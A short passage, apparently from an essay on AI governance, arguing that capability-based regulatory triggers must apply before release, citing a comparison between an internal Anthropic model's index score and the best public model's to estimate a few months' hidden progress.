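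Any trigger also has to apply before release, because a rule based on public models would miss progress that exists only in internal ones. Lifland (2026) notes in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Kaplan's post mentions an internal model with a score of 186.3 on Anthropic's index, while the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, has 179.4. The difference is about five months of progress at Anthropic's pace before Mythos Preview, or three months at the faster pace of about 29 points a year.
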